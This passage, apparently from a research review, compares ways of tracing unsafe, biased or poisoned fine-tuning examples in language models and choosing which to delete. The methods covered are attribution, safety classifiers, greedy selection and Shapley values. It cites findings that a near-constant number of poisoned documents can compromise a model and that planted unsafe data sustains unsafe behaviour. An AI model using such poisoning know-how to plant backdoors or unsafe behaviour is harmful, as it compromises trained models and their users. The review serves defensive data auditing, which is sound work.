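Attribution did best each time, but its lead over the best classifier in the first and last rows is only one prompt. The test sets are small, with 30 prompts for ToxicChat and 20 for XSTest-Response. The comparison leaves out random deletion, but this matters little because 100 random examples would contain fewer than one unsafe example on average. In both Gemma experiments, training on the filtered data produced a safer model than training on ordinary chats alone. The planted data also included more than 100 refusals of unsafe requests, most of which probably remained after the deletion.

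In the first row, the attribution list included 51 of the 97 unsafe examples, but the model remained almost as unsafe as before. This is consistent with redundancy, since the other 46 examples could sustain the behaviour. In the second row, the list included 52 and the unsafe rate fell by 23 points, so the number of examples left behind cannot fully explain the results. Pan and colleagues did not vary the redundancy of the planted data, and they note that all of it came from one source at a time.

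They also tested gender bias, a harm that safety classifiers do not cover, by mixing 150 biased examples into 10,000 biographies used to train a model to predict a person's occupation. They measured the bias as the share of male physicians whom the model recognised as physicians minus the same share for female physicians. Deleting the 100 examples ranked highest by attribution reduced this gap from 0.16 to 0.14 in Llama-3-8B and from 0.08 to 0.02 in Gemma-2-9B. Deleting 100 examples chosen by text similarity raised it to 0.28 in Llama-3-8B and lowered it to 0.04 in Gemma-2-9B.

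In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for finding fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary chats. They deleted the 30 examples ranked highest by LESS, a gradient-similarity score, and the retrained model was safer. They also scored how well each method detects unsafe examples, where 1 means that every unsafe example ranks above every safe one. For Llama-3.1-8B, LESS scored 0.63, and similarity between the model's internal representations scored 0.99. WildGuard scored 0.83.

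The order of the methods changed when Jiao and colleagues added refusals of unsafe requests to the ordinary chats. LESS fell to 0.37 and representation similarity to 0.59, while WildGuard stayed at 0.82. The attribution methods mistook many refusals for unsafe examples because the two are similar in subject and style. In an audit, this mistake wastes budget, and deleting the refusals may make the misbehaviour worse. SimpleLoRIF also deleted some plain refusals from Tulu 3, although the models became safer overall.

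A good classifier is better than attribution for flagging examples with harmful content, but the evidence favours attribution for choosing which examples to delete. Paulo and colleagues compared the two methods on an equal mix of good and bad advice. The classifier WildGuard separated good from bad almost perfectly, scoring 0.9998 where chance is 0.5, while the influence function scored 0.917. Yet deleting examples by influence changed the model's misalignment at least as much as deleting them by WildGuard's score.

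### Choosing examples for a person to read

Someone who reads the selected examples needs a short list without repetition. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, score such a list as a whole. Let g be the gradient of the answer that needs explaining, and g(i) the gradient of training example i. They combine the gradients of the examples in a set S to approximate g, and measure the relative error

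‖g − Σ over i in S of t(i) · g(i)‖² / ‖g‖²

The weights t(i) are nonnegative and add up to 1. An error of 0 means that the examples reproduce the gradient exactly, and an error of 1 is the same as approximating the gradient by zero. A second copy of an example does not reduce the error, so redundant examples do not improve the approximation.

Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on Tulu 3 and chose lists of 1 to 25 examples to explain each of 1,000 answers. They compared the top of each ranking with greedy selection from its top 100. The greedy method can maximise coverage, using the facility-location function, or balance coverage against the original score. For lists of ten, the approximate errors were:

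| Basis of the ranking | Top ten | Score and coverage balanced | Coverage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based influence (two methods) | 194 and 169 | 106 and 105 | 90 and 85 |
| Words shared with the answer | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

Greedy selection for coverage halves the error of both gradient-based lists. In a case that Schoenegger and Roth describe in detail, several top-ranked examples had very similar prompts, and the balanced selection kept only one of them. With the word-overlap ranking, coverage helps only when combined with the original score.

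Even the improved gradient-based lists did far worse than ten random examples, which had an error of about 1.8. The ten least influential examples did better still, with an error close to 1. Schoenegger and Roth argue that such examples suit an explanation of the model's answer because they are the least likely to alter it. A simpler reason may be that the formula favours short gradients. Because the weights add up to 1, the combined gradient cannot be longer than the longest gradient in the list, so an error of 194 is only possible if some of the chosen gradients are about 13 times as long as g. The formula therefore gives higher errors for examples with long gradients, even when they are relevant, and lower errors for examples with gradients close to zero.

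The researchers also trained each model for one step on the selected examples and compared the result with one step on a random set. Across all lists, the score was almost unrelated to how much this raised the probability of the original answer (a correlation of 0.09). Among lists with an error below 1, the correlation was 0.58. The gradient-based lists in the table all have errors above 1, so this test does not establish that halving their error makes them more useful. The results are good evidence that greedy selection makes a short list less repetitive. It is still unclear whether greedy selection helps a person understand an unsafe behaviour, because the data were general instructions and no one read the lists as part of the experiment.

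### When the highest values do not form the best set

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, directly compared a Shapley ranking with greedy selection. The players in their Shapley calculation are whole data sources that a developer could use to make a model safer. Since measuring every combination with a real model would be infeasible, they simulated 90 utility functions with 20 sources each. They built in diminishing returns, redundant sources and complementary ones. Because they knew the utility of all 1,048,576 subsets, they could calculate exact Shapley values and find the best set of every size.

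The table gives the share of the possible improvement that each method achieved, where 0% is the average result for random sets of k sources and 100% is the result for the best such set.

| k | Shapley ranking | Leave-one-out ranking | Ranking by utility alone | Greedy selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 61% | 36% | 53% | 85% |
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 47% | 83% |
| 7 | 69% | 57% | 38% | 83% |
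| 9 | 69% | 64% | 32% | 83% |

The Shapley ranking is much better than chance at every size, unlike in the worst case of the duplicate-group theorem, but it misses about a third of the improvement. For k of 3 or more, that is roughly twice as much as greedy selection misses. The Shapley ranking does not reliably rank the best single source first, because it averages over larger sets in which that source may be redundant. Greedy selection needs only 144 measurements to choose nine sources.

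These percentages depend on how much redundancy and complementarity Zhou and colleagues put into the simulation, so they cannot be used to estimate the gap in a real fine-tuning set. In a test with a real model and ten sources, the four chosen by greedy selection had a utility of 0.94, compared with 0.56 for the top four by leave-one-out and 0.53 for random sets. That test did not include a Shapley ranking, and it placed the data in the model's prompt instead of retraining the model.

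### Harm that depends on numbers or combinations

Some harms may depend on how many bad examples are present. Reddy and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Alexandra Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned documents needed to compromise a language model stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. Some poisoned data may also do little alone and become harmful only when combined with clean data.

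The finding about document counts is a reason to set a deletion budget as a number of examples instead of a percentage. If clean examples did strengthen poisoned ones, the two would be complementary, and Shapley values would assign the clean examples part of the credit. An auditor who saw clean examples near the top of a ranking might dismiss them as errors, and they would contain nothing for a content classifier to flag.

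### Comparisons that these studies did not make

The studies differ in what they scored and in how directly they tested the result:

| Study | What it scored | How it chose the set | Retraining | Test of redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kowal and colleagues | Examples and topic clusters | Ranking; cluster scores are sums | Yes | No |
| Paulo and colleagues | Examples | Ranking | Yes, 12 runs per deletion | No |
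| Reddy and colleagues | Examples | Ranking | Yes, 3 runs per model | No |
| Pan and colleagues | Examples | Ranking | Yes | No |
| Jiao and colleagues | Examples | Ranking | Yes | No |
| Schoenegger and Roth | Examples and whole lists | Ranking and greedy selection | One training step | Yes, on general instructions |
| Zhou and colleagues | Data sources and sets of them | Ranking and greedy selection | Not for the Shapley comparison | Yes, in simulations |

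None of these studies compared a Shapley ranking, greedy selection and clustering on the same safety data. None planted groups of near-copies in a fine-tuning set to see which method finds the main cause of an unsafe behaviour, recomputed the scores after each deletion, or compared deleting whole groups of near-copies with deleting the same number of top-ranked examples. Song and colleagues' In-Context Shapley method comes closest to a Shapley audit of safety data, but they did not compare it with greedy selection or clustering.

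With the career-advice data, an auditor could feasibly delete 118 examples at a time, retrain and recompute the influence scores each round, and reach a 20% deletion in ten rounds. At 12 runs per round, this would take 120 short fine-tuning runs, compared with the 12 that Paulo and colleagues used for each deletion. A full Shapley ranking by retraining would take far more runs, because even one random order of the 5,900 examples takes 5,900 runs.
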